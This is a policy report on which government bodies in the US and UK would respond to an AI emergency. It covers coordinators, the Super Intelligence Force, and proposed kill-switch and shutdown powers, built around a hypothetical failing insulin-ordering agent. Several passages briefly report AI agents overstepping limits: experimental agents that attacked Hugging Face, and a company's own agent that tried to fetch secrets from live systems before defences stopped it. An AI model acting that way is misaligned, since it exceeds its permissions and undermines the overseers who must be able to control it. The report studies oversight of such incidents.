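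Their best example is the joint standards for cars that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Transportation Department issued in 2010. The first agency regulates greenhouse gases from vehicles and the second regulates fuel economy, so each could have made car companies redesign the same engine. Under the joint standards, a manufacturer could satisfy both agencies with a single fleet. The agencies had a president who wanted a deal, an industry that wanted one set of rules, and almost a year to work out the details. In an emergency, AI agencies might have similar support from the president and industry, but they would not have that much time, so they would have to work out the details beforehand.

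Written agreements on their own have a weaker record. In 2005 the GAO counted 71 agreements between federal agencies on food safety, and found that the agencies had no adequate way to track them and did not always carry them out. Freeman and Rossi warn that courts will rarely enforce such agreements, and recommend that agencies record what coordination costs and whether it works. There is little evidence from emergencies, though the FBI's long partnership with the nuclear laboratories suggests that agreements last longer when people rehearse them.

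AI agencies have begun to use the same methods. NIST signed an agreement with the Energy Department's Office of Science in August 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, but it covers research, not who would respond to a failing AI agent. The October practices set out a joint procedure, mainly for companies. No public document sets out a similar procedure for the officials who would receive a company's call.

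Such a document could be short. For the insulin case, it would name the health department as lead and CAISSI as technical adviser. The NSA would join if there were signs of a foreign attack. CAISSI would have an hour to give its first opinion, after which the health department could decide without it. One agency would speak to the supplier for all of them. The document would also specify who settles disagreements, which neither the 2016 cyber directive nor the October practices do.

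The agencies could write this in a few weeks and test it in an afternoon, whereas a merger would take years to settle. But the White House could also quickly set it aside, as it did when it kept CAISI out of meetings with the agencies it was supposed to advise. If Congress legally required consultation with CAISI, later officials would find it harder to exclude the centre, though the law could not make anyone follow its advice.

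## Can a coordinator or task force do the job without a new agency?

Agencies can agree in writing who leads in an AI emergency, but somebody has to hold them to it. A president can give that job to a coordinator without waiting for Congress or moving any staff. American presidents have appointed coordinators for problems such as drugs, disease and computer faults, with mixed results.

### What a coordinator can and cannot do

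A coordinator's most useful asset is access to the head of government. If the health department and CISA disagree about how much of the insulin agent to shut down, a coordinator cannot order either to give way, but she can call the White House chief of staff and get a decision from the president within the hour. Often she won't need to call, because officials would rather settle a dispute themselves than have the president hear about it. This depends on officials believing the president would back her.

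Some coordinators also review agencies' spending plans before the president sends his budget to Congress, so they can see if three agencies are paying for the same AI tests and none is paying for night staff. The director of national drug control policy has unusually strong budget powers because he must certify that agencies' drug budgets are adequate. In 1997 the director, Barry McCaffrey, refused to certify the Pentagon's drug budget and asked for another $141 million, and the Pentagon added part of it. A coordinator could use budget review to get a duty rota funded for next year, but it wouldn't help once an emergency had started.

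A coordinator usually needs only a small staff, often with people on loan from other agencies, so the office can start work within weeks. It can track who has promised to do what, but it cannot examine an AI agent's logs or deliver insulin, so it depends on other agencies having competent people. If CISA's best engineers have left, the coordinator can tell the president about the gap but cannot fill it. The coordinator also cannot make a company or a state governor do anything the law does not already let the government require.

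Three American cases show how much coordinators differ:

| | Year 2000 conversion council | Ebola response coordinator | National Cyber Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place | February 1998 to spring 2000 | October 2014 to February 2015 | Since 2021 |
| Created by | Executive order | President's appointment | Act of Congress |
| Own staff | A small office, with others on loan | Very few | Up to 75 under the original law |
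| Access | Chair was an assistant to the president | Reported to two senior White House advisers | Heads an office in the Executive Office of the President |
| Power over budgets | None, but the budget office helped | None | Reviews agencies' cyber budgets but cannot change them |

### The Year 2000 council

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Twenty-three months before the deadline of 1 January 2000, President Clinton created a council to deal with the problem. Its chair, John Koskinen, had recently run management at the White House budget office, so agency heads already knew him as someone with influence over their budgets.

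Koskinen left the repair of the government's computers to the agencies. More than 30 of them sent representatives to the council, which formed working groups by industry and had each agency talk to the companies it already dealt with. The budget office published every agency's progress each quarter and had threatened to withhold money for other technology projects from the agencies furthest behind. Congress provided more than $3 billion in emergency funds, and in October 1998 it passed a law that made it harder to sue companies over Year 2000 information they had shared in good faith.

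Agencies had repaired about a third of their most important systems when the council began work, and more than 99 per cent by mid-December 1999. The council opened a $50 million information centre, staffed largely by officials on loan, to collect reports from agencies, industries and other countries as the year changed to 2000. Little went wrong, although a Pentagon system that processed spy satellite images failed for several hours.

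People disagree about how much credit the council deserves for this success. Italy and Russia spent far less on repairs and also had few serious failures, so some of the American work may have been unnecessary. But other countries benefited from fixes that American software companies had made. The council at least got dozens of agencies to finish a dull job on time, which the government was not on course to do when Koskinen arrived.

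### The Ebola coordinator

On 30 September 2014, doctors in Dallas diagnosed the first case of Ebola in the United States. The patient died, and two nurses who had treated him caught the virus. On 17 October, President Obama named Ron Klain Ebola response coordinator. Critics pointed out that Klain, a lawyer, had no medical background, but he had been chief of staff to two vice presidents and knew how to get decisions made in the White House.

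Klain started work on 22 October. Two days later, the governors of New York and New Jersey ordered quarantines for health workers returning from treating Ebola patients in West Africa. The White House thought the policy would discourage volunteers, but states hold most quarantine powers, and Klain could not overrule them. New Jersey kept one nurse in a tent for about three days before letting her go home.

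Klain had more success with money and hospitals. In December Congress approved about $5.4 billion of the roughly $6.2 billion that Obama had requested. The number of American hospitals ready to treat Ebola patients rose from three to more than 50 by the time Klain left in February 2015. Nobody else caught the virus in the United States after his appointment, though he cannot take all the credit. Before his first day, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had tightened its advice on protective clothing, and new cases in Liberia had begun to fall.

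Klain had a good record as a coordinator, but he later argued that the White House needed a permanent pandemic unit, so he did not think appointing a coordinator during each outbreak was enough. One reason was the delay, since he started work 22 days after the first diagnosis. In the insulin shortage, a coordinator who started that late would arrive nearly three weeks after the weekend ended.

### The National Cyber Director

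The first Trump administration abolished the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator. Lawmakers wanted a post that a president could not simply abolish, so Congress created the National Cyber Director in January 2021. The director advises the president, writes the national cybersecurity strategy and checks whether agencies' budgets fit it.

The office was slow to start. The first director, Chris Inglis, started in July 2021, but Congress did not fund the office properly until November, when it provided $21 million. The strategy followed in March 2023. In 2024 the GAO found that the strategy and its implementation plan lacked good measures of results and full cost estimates.

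The director also had a rival inside the White House. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, had started months before Inglis and worked on many of the same problems. In late 2024, Neuberger briefed reporters on the American response to Chinese hackers in the country's telephone networks. The law that created the director's office still let the president rely on somebody else in a crisis.

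Sean Cairncross, the director during the dispute over the Mythos model, was removed, but his office survived because it is established in law.

### Why some coordinators succeed

The deadline of 1 January 2000 helped Koskinen a great deal, since no agency could ask for an extension. But Klain did well without one, so a deadline is not essential.

Koskinen coordinated the repair of one kind of programming fault before the new year, and Klain coordinated the effort to stop one virus from spreading. Agencies could tell when each job was finished. The National Cyber Director deals with thousands of attackers who keep changing their methods, so the job never ends. Comparing the three directly is therefore unfair to the cyber office, which has the hardest task.

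Koskinen and Klain also had standing with the presidents they worked for, which the cyber directors could not count on. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of standing from the effect of a simpler task. Still, the coordinator with the strongest legal basis had the most trouble being treated as the leader, so a law did not make up for a lack of the president's confidence, as was also true of the pandemic office.

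Preparing for AI emergencies is much more like the cyber director's job than Klain's, because there is no date to prepare for and the threats range from failing hospital software to engineered viruses. Once an emergency begins, the job becomes more like Klain's, with one problem to solve and a president who wants it solved. A coordinator might therefore do better during an AI emergency than in the years before it, provided she is already in post when it starts.

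### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump chose a task force led by a coordinator. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), which gives it better access than Klain formally had.

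The members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. A group this powerful could get almost any agency to cooperate if its members agreed, but Bessent and Sacks had taken opposite sides on AI scrutiny that summer.

Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'* noted that he has no background in the technology industry. This need not disqualify him, since Klain had no background in medicine. But Klain could call on the government's large public health agencies, while Clayton has a testing centre with a few dozen staff at most.

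Clayton's main job, Director of National Intelligence, is also a coordinating role. Congress created it in 2004 to bring the intelligence agencies together. Project 2025, a conservative policy programme for a new Republican administration, says the law left the director with vague powers that depend on who holds the post and how far the White House supports them. The source is partisan, but the cyber directors had a similar experience. If Clayton loses the White House's support, the Force will probably lose its influence too.

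### What the charter asks for

El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that Trump's announcement did not explain what authority the Force would have. Most public information about the Force's charter comes from a Wall Street Journal report that other outlets relayed. According to Arab News, the charter directs the Force to "develop plans for responding to SI-enabled threats to our society" while preventing too much regulation. The Force must also recommend ways to improve the government's response "under existing authorities", meaning the legal powers agencies already have.

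This instruction speeds up the work because nobody has to wait for Congress. The Force could recommend that the health department lead on hospital failures, or that CAISSI keep someone on duty at night, and the president could order both the next day. But if the review finds that nobody has the power to make a supplier switch off its agent, a better plan for using existing powers will not fix that.

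The charter leaves some room for new law. Hindustan Times reported that it proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Clayton has also said the group will consider what Congress could do. The final report is due to cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models, the possible effects of excessive regulation, and AI risks to industries such as energy, transport and farming.

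### The first meeting

*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force's 120-day period began when it adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026. The period therefore ends on 12 February 2027. It would end on 1 February if it had begun with Trump's announcement.

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported how the leaders divided the work:

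| Work | Led by |
|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson |
| Putting the White House accord with AI companies into practice | Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross |
| Study of AI risks | David Sacks |

Six AI companies signed the accord in September, a voluntary pledge on outside reviews and internal checks. Its working group lost one of its two leaders when the White House replaced Cairncross in November.

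Sacks co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which will write the risk study. According to Gold, the study will cover model control, cybersecurity, infrastructure protection, biosecurity and other research that people could use for good or harm. Model control should include agents that act without instruction. A faulty update to an ordinary hospital system does not fit neatly under any of these headings, although the council could treat it as an infrastructure risk.

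None of the four leaders runs a department that deals with hospitals, power stations or disaster relief. Kupor, who leads on infrastructure, could be very useful in finding AI specialists, which is closer to his job. But he will need the health and energy departments to tell him what happens when an ordering system or a substation fails.

### A new way for companies to report breaches

Michael's committee has the task closest to emergency response. According to the White House's account of the meeting, quoted by CNA, he will review and develop ways for AI companies to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues. If "other issues" includes malfunctions, these notifications could cover the insulin agent as well as hackers.

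MeriTalk reported that Clayton used the visa application case to explain why the Force was considering compulsory reports. But the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan. Clayton told CNBC that any enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department.

Existing enforcers could do the job to some extent. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, which might include a company that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one. But such cases take months or years, so they can only punish a late report. A company that never made such a promise also might not have broken any rule.

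Enforcement may also discourage the early calls that Clayton wants. He has asked for "candid and comprehensive" conversations between government and industry, but the head of the FTC is one of his vice chairs. An engineer who isn't sure whether an agent has malfunctioned may ask the company's lawyers before telling a group that includes a possible prosecutor. Aviation has worked around this problem since the 1970s by having NASA, which cannot suspend anyone's licence, collect confidential safety reports from pilots and pass the lessons to the regulator without the pilots' names. The Force could similarly have companies send their first warning to CAISSI, which has no power to punish them, and leave the legal questions until the danger is over.

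### The Justice Department's task force

On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which an attorney general's memorandum had established on 13 October. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss co-chair it. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* reports that the members come from the FBI and from divisions including national security, antitrust and fraud.

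The group organises the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and tries to keep offices from interfering with each other, which is a real danger in a department with more than 90 US attorneys' offices. If an AI agent defrauded customers in ten states, ten offices might each demand the same records from the same company. The task force can ask offices to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It also takes over the work of an AI task force from January 2026, so the department still has only one.

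This should reduce the number of contacts inside the government. The memorandum makes the Justice Department's group the main point of contact with Clayton's Force, so his staff no longer need to work out which division to ask. A company gets less help, because it may still have to contact the FBI, CISA, CAISSI and the NSA about a single break-in by its agent. Michael's protocol could add another report, or replace several if every agency agreed to share one form.

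Two groups with nearly the same name could also cause confusion. A company that needs help containing an AI agent could search for the "Super Intelligence Task Force" and find prosecutors instead. The Justice Department's group handles investigations and legal policy, and nothing in its published duties suggests that it would direct an emergency response.

### The complaint from Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times. Representative Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, asked whether it would produce real protections or be a public relations exercise.

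The administration does not appear to have answered either of them directly. According to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, it generally prefers voluntary audits and stronger internal controls to new regulations because it believes they help the United States stay ahead of China. Clayton says safeguards can develop through dialogue with industry, as they did in finance under the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

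His comparison supports the critics' case more than his own. Bankers discuss their risk models with the Federal Reserve knowing that it can restrict what their banks do. Congress gave both financial regulators legal powers and permanent staff, neither of which the Force has. Trahan has proposed something closer to that arrangement. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft, which she led with Jay Obernolte, would have made the testing centre permanent and required large developers to report critical safety incidents.

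Trahan's complaint is weaker if the Force only has to write a report. Koskinen's council had no law of its own either, and nobody needed it after the spring of 2000. But AI companies will still have incidents to report after February, so someone needs to run a reporting system permanently.

The charter lets the White House extend the Force's work beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to a government agency, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The White House does not seem to have announced either step or said which agency might take over. If the recommendations need legislation, they will go to a Congress with new Democratic majorities. That Congress will probably investigate the AI companies, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

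### Could the Force run an emergency response?

On paper, the Force is advisory. Its known tasks are to assess risks, review reporting, develop plans and make recommendations. No public document gives it command over other agencies in an emergency, and there is no sign that it has its own duty officer or technical staff.

In practice, the Force has already done a little more than advise. It took the public lead in the visa application case and gave Anthropic instructions. Anthropic had good reasons to cooperate, since it had come forward itself and wanted to stay on good terms with the government. The incident was also harmless and already over, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would obey the Force if that meant cutting off thousands of paying customers.

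If the insulin agent failed before the Force's term ended, Clayton would almost certainly get involved. He could reach the supplier's chief executive and the president faster than most officials could, and as intelligence director he could find out whether a foreign government was responsible. But he would have to borrow engineers from CAISSI or the NSA and rely on the health department to say how long patients could wait.

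The health department might also hold back because it assumed the Force was in charge, while the Force waited for the department's advice. The president could prevent this by naming the lead departments in advance and leaving Clayton to settle disputes or take them to the White House.

The reporting channel will need a permanent operator more urgently than the Force's other work does, because if Michael's committee gives companies a number to call, someone will have to answer it on 13 February.

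## Does AI need emergency powers of its own, and who should hold them?

The person who answers that phone may know exactly what is wrong with an AI agent and still be unable to make anyone stop it. Suppose the supplier of the insulin-ordering agent refuses to switch it off on Friday night. Its lawyers point out that the agent is ordering every other drug correctly and that the company has promised hundreds of hospitals uninterrupted service. The health department can argue with the company, but it cannot order the company to act unless it has the legal power to do so.

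A legislature can create such a power by adding a clause to a law and naming an existing minister to hold it, without creating an agency. The power might even help a supplier that wants to cooperate. If the supplier cuts off hospitals voluntarily, they may sue it for breach of contract, but a government order would give it a much better defence.

Britain already has a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which can include disruption to health services. In principle, that could cover the insulin shortage. But ministers can use the act only if existing laws might be too slow or too weak, and they did not use it even during the COVID-19 pandemic. The act also does not ensure that data centre operators know how to switch off one customer's AI system. Several members of Parliament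 therefore tried in 2026 to add an AI emergency power to a different law.

### The powers already in the British bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the 2018 rules for organisations that run essential services. It extends them to data centres and IT service companies, and lets regulators designate important suppliers as critical. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) explains that a minister could also direct regulators and the organisations they supervise to respond to a cyber threat to national security. For example, the minister might tell an electricity company to isolate a high-risk network.

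That may be enough when a foreign state uses AI to attack the power grid. It is a poor fit for the insulin shortage, because a faulty software update is not obviously a threat to national security. The bill also might not regulate the agent's supplier.

### Alex Sobel's shutdown clause

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a power with a broader trigger. His amendment would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. According to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

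- something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer system
- an AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to the problem, whether or not it was acting autonomously
- the problem posed a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

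The insulin shortage would probably qualify. The trigger does not require an attacker, so the minister would not have to wait to learn whether the cause was a hack or a bad update.

Data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, a data centre would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before it could reopen. Breaking these rules would be a crime, and officials could then close the building or turn off its systems themselves. An operator could challenge that enforcement in the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation.

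The exercises may be the most useful part. Ordering a data centre to turn off the insulin agent is easy, but an engineer there has to know which of thousands of servers run it and whether a backup copy will start automatically in another building. Parliament could require exercises like these even if it rejected the shutdown power.

The clause also has gaps. It applies only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, so an experimental agent like the ones that attacked Hugging Face might not be covered. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, argued that the power would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain. But a model still in development might not be available to enough people for the minister to act.

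The clause does not require the minister to take technical advice or to consider whether a shutdown would do more harm than the fault. It also sets no time limit on a shutdown, and the checks required before reopening could keep a data centre closed longer than patients can wait.

Eleven other MPs sponsored Sobel's amendment, including Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, but the government did not endorse it. MPs debated it on 16 June 2026 (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). That day they voted down several other amendments and passed the bill without a recorded vote (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). Sobel's amendment does not appear to have gone to a vote, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it.

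### Three proposals in the House of Lords

Lord Clement-Jones revived the idea in September with the kill switch that the government rejected, and his version also covered both AI systems and data centres. He called it a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

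The list of stages in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) shows that peers were examining the bill in Grand Committee that month. Grand Committees do not hold votes, and a single objection blocks a change.

Clement-Jones did not favour ministerial powers in general. He also tried to remove a part of the bill that would let ministers use regulations to change how Parliament scrutinises the codes of practice made under the bill (UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026)).

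Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments to give AISI statutory powers. Mondaq reported that recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, prompted them. AISI currently relies on companies to let it test their models. A legal right to demand logs would help it assess the insulin agent on Friday night, even if a minister still decided whether to shut the agent down.

An earlier, more modest Commons amendment would have required the national cyber incident team to send AISI, within 72 hours, technical information about any reported incident that materially involved machine learning. AISI would have learned from these reports, but they would have arrived after the insulin emergency had ended.

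Lord Birt wanted a single regulator, the Office for Cyber Resilience. He argued that the bill was too narrow because it covered only 12 infrastructure sectors, and the office could have recommended adding more as new threats emerged. Lord Holmes, who had once proposed a single regulator for AI, supported him. With a single regulator, a company wouldn't have to work out which of several bodies regulates it. However, Birt's office would mainly have enforced cyber rules, which is a different job from running an emergency response. The government rejected the single-regulator model.

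### The government's own clause

The government left open the possibility of some new powers. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. On 12 October, the government promised measures against AI risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). These included strengthening the cyber bill and finding ways to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

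A week later the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. The detailed rules would follow consultation with industry.

Commentators disagree about how far the clause goes. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) warned that the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make them run their own tests. If a British energy company used a foreign model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thought the clause too weak because it lets the government gather information only when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

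They could both be right, since a broad power to investigate can have a narrow trigger. But the trigger is not very clear. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

Miller, who works at the company HelmGuard, gave an example of what it would miss. HelmGuard's defences stopped one of its own agents from fetching secrets from the company's live systems. Because no incident resulted, the company could choose whether to report the attempt.

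Neither writer describes a power to switch anything off. The government's clause would therefore help officials investigate the insulin failure afterwards, but probably would not help them stop the agent on Friday night.

| Proposal | Main effect | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel's amendment | Minister can shut down AI systems and data centres | Not in the bill that the Commons passed in June |
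| Clement-Jones's amendment | Similar shutdown power | Rejected by the government in September |
| Tarassenko's amendments | Legal powers for AISI | No sign that Parliament adopted them |
| Birt's amendment | Single cyber regulator | Opposed by the government, with no sign of adoption |
| Government's clause | Power to investigate incidents involving AI agents | Added by the Lords; the bill does not appear to be law yet |

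Creating new powers can take as long as creating a new agency. The government announced this bill in July 2024 and introduced it in November 2025, and MPs were still debating it a year later. The detailed rules on AI agents cannot take effect until even later.

### The American bill and the export controls

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the United States a power closer to Sobel's and put Homeland Security in charge. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, announced the bill with colleagues from both parties in July 2026.

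Homeland Security is a reasonable choice because CISA and FEMA already belong to it. But it would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom knows how long a hospital can manage without its ordering system. The bill does not appear to have advanced since July. If Congress does not pass it before the new members arrive in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

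In June 2026 the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models without waiting for a new law. Horizon noted that the Commerce Department had until then applied export controls mostly to hardware, such as chips and chipmaking machines. Onwurah told the Commons on 16 June that foreign nationals had lost access to Fable 5.

American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner as an export even if both people are in the United States. This probably explains why the restriction applied to foreign nationals as well as to foreign countries.

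Mythos later returned on a limited basis, but it is unclear how long Fable 5 stayed restricted. In Britain, the episode strengthened the case for relying less on American technology. Onwurah cited it as evidence that a foreign government's decision could derail the British government's plans for digital services. In the Lords the same day, an adviser to Britain's national AI institute said people had known for a while that access to American models might be restricted (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*).

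Export controls worked quickly because the law already existed and the company obeyed. They would be much less useful against the insulin agent, because they can limit who uses a model or where it goes but cannot stop American hospitals from using a faulty product made by an American company. Companies also have few ways to challenge export controls, because Congress exempted most of these decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. A power written for AI emergencies could fit the problem better and offer more protection against mistakes.

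### When a shutdown does more harm than the fault

A quick decision to shut down the wrong system could hurt more people than the original fault. Suppose officials expect a complete shutdown of the insulin agent to harm ten patients, because tired pharmacists will make mistakes when they order everything by telephone. Blocking only the insulin orders would lead to two patients being harmed if the cause is a software fault, but 50 if an attacker controls the agent and can tamper with other drugs. In this invented example, the safer option depends on the cause, so the minister needs evidence about whether it is a fault or an attack.

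If *p* is the probability of an attack, the expected number of patients harmed by the partial block is 2(1 − *p*) + 50*p*, or 2 + 48*p*. This exceeds ten when *p* is greater than one in six. A minister who puts the chance of an attack at one in three should choose the complete shutdown, because the partial block would harm 18 patients on average. If AISI then reads the logs and lowers the estimate to one in 20, the partial block becomes the better choice, because it would harm 4.4 patients on average.

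Sobel's clause would make both decisions legal, because the minister could have reasonable grounds to believe there was an emergency in both cases, but one decision would harm more patients than necessary. A better clause would require the minister to compare the harm from shutting the system down with the harm from leaving it on, and to choose the narrowest order that would work. Closing a whole data centre should be the last resort, because it also hosts services for other customers, such as banks and councils.

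A minister could also deliberately misuse emergency powers, for example by threatening to close an AI service that had embarrassed the government or by using an emergency order to win a commercial dispute. The American export decision is a warning, because rivalry among the president's advisers seems to have shaped it more than technical evidence did.

But refusing to create a power does not prevent misuse. In an emergency, ministers may stretch existing law, which may lack the safeguards Parliament would have written for AI. This is a good reason to agree on the limits before an emergency happens.

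### Models in other countries

Closing a data centre in London will not stop the insulin agent if it runs on servers in Virginia. The bill applies to organisations that provide regulated services in Britain, even if they have no base there, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. But Sobel's power worked through data centres, and a British minister cannot send officials to close one in Virginia.

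Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported a kill switch but said it solved only half the problem because Britain depended heavily on foreign technology. He would benefit if the government bought more British cloud services, but he is right that a shutdown power has limited reach while many of the most important systems run abroad.

Smith argued that more regulation could also delay the release of AI models in Britain. She cited research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union. Those delays happened before the government's clause became law, so they cannot show its effect. A shutdown power for rare emergencies would probably deter companies less than regular inspections would.

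The British government could also give its orders to the agent's users. It runs most hospitals through the National Health Service, so the health department could tell them to disconnect the agent, no matter where its servers were. The same order would work for a model that anyone can download and no company can switch off remotely, provided the government knew who was using it. Attackers would ignore the order, so a British minister would have to ask the American government or the hosting company for help.

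### Who should hold the power?

A minister, a technical body such as AISI and a cyber regulator could each hold a shutdown power.

| Possible holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Answers to Parliament and can weigh medical, economic and security risks | May act for political reasons or misunderstand the AI system |
| Technical body | Can judge what the system is doing and whether a shutdown would work | Knows less about the effects on patients and businesses |
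| Cyber regulator | Knows the companies it supervises and is less exposed to political pressure | Normally works through notices and appeals that take weeks |

AISI has the specialists, but it relies on companies to show it their models and report problems. Engineers might be less open with an institute that could shut down their product at short notice. With that power, AISI would also have to decide how many cancelled operations or unpaid wages were acceptable, which is a political judgement. Its advice would matter more if ministers had to obtain it before acting, or explain in writing why they had not waited for it.

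A regulator is more attractive if the main worry is political misuse. The regulator could have a limited power to stop one company's system while it investigated. But the insulin agent might affect several regulators' sectors, and one of them would have to decide for the others. Birt's single office would avoid that problem, but the government would first have to set it up.

A minister is therefore best placed to make the final decision, because somebody has to answer publicly for the patients harmed by either choice. The government would still have to decide which minister. British laws usually give powers to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department, so the health secretary and the home secretary could both claim the same power. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, whose minister is often not a Secretary of State. The government could name the health secretary for hospitals and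 the energy secretary for the grid. If an emergency hit both, the prime minister could choose between the two ministers.

### Limits on the power

A time limit would make an emergency order safer. The order could expire after 48 hours unless the minister renewed it with fresh technical advice. Regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act expire after 30 days at most, and after seven if Parliament has not approved them. The limit would also have to apply to any checks required before restarting, or a data centre could stay closed long after the order had expired.

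Courts can act faster than Parliament. A High Court judge can hear an urgent case at night or at the weekend, while Sobel's clause would have given the minister seven days to report to Parliament. The company should be able to challenge both the order and any later enforcement. It should normally obey the order while the judge considers the case, because otherwise it could use the hearing to keep a dangerous system running. The judge would also need to see the technical advice that the minister received, since few judges can interpret an agent's logs.

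Parliament's job would be to check afterwards whether the minister had used the power properly. Secrecy could prevent this, as MPs found with the bill's existing national security directions. In February 2026 a minister assured the Conservative MP Ben Spencer that some part of Parliament would be able to examine directions even if the public versions were redacted. A later letter called laying copies before Parliament the government's "default position", which Spencer thought was slightly different from the minister's assurance (Hansard, 2026).

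Under another amendment to the bill, on threats from foreign states, the government would publish what it safely could and send the rest to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can read classified material. Applying the same rule to AI shutdowns would let MPs and peers see the evidence without revealing to attackers which weakness to use next.
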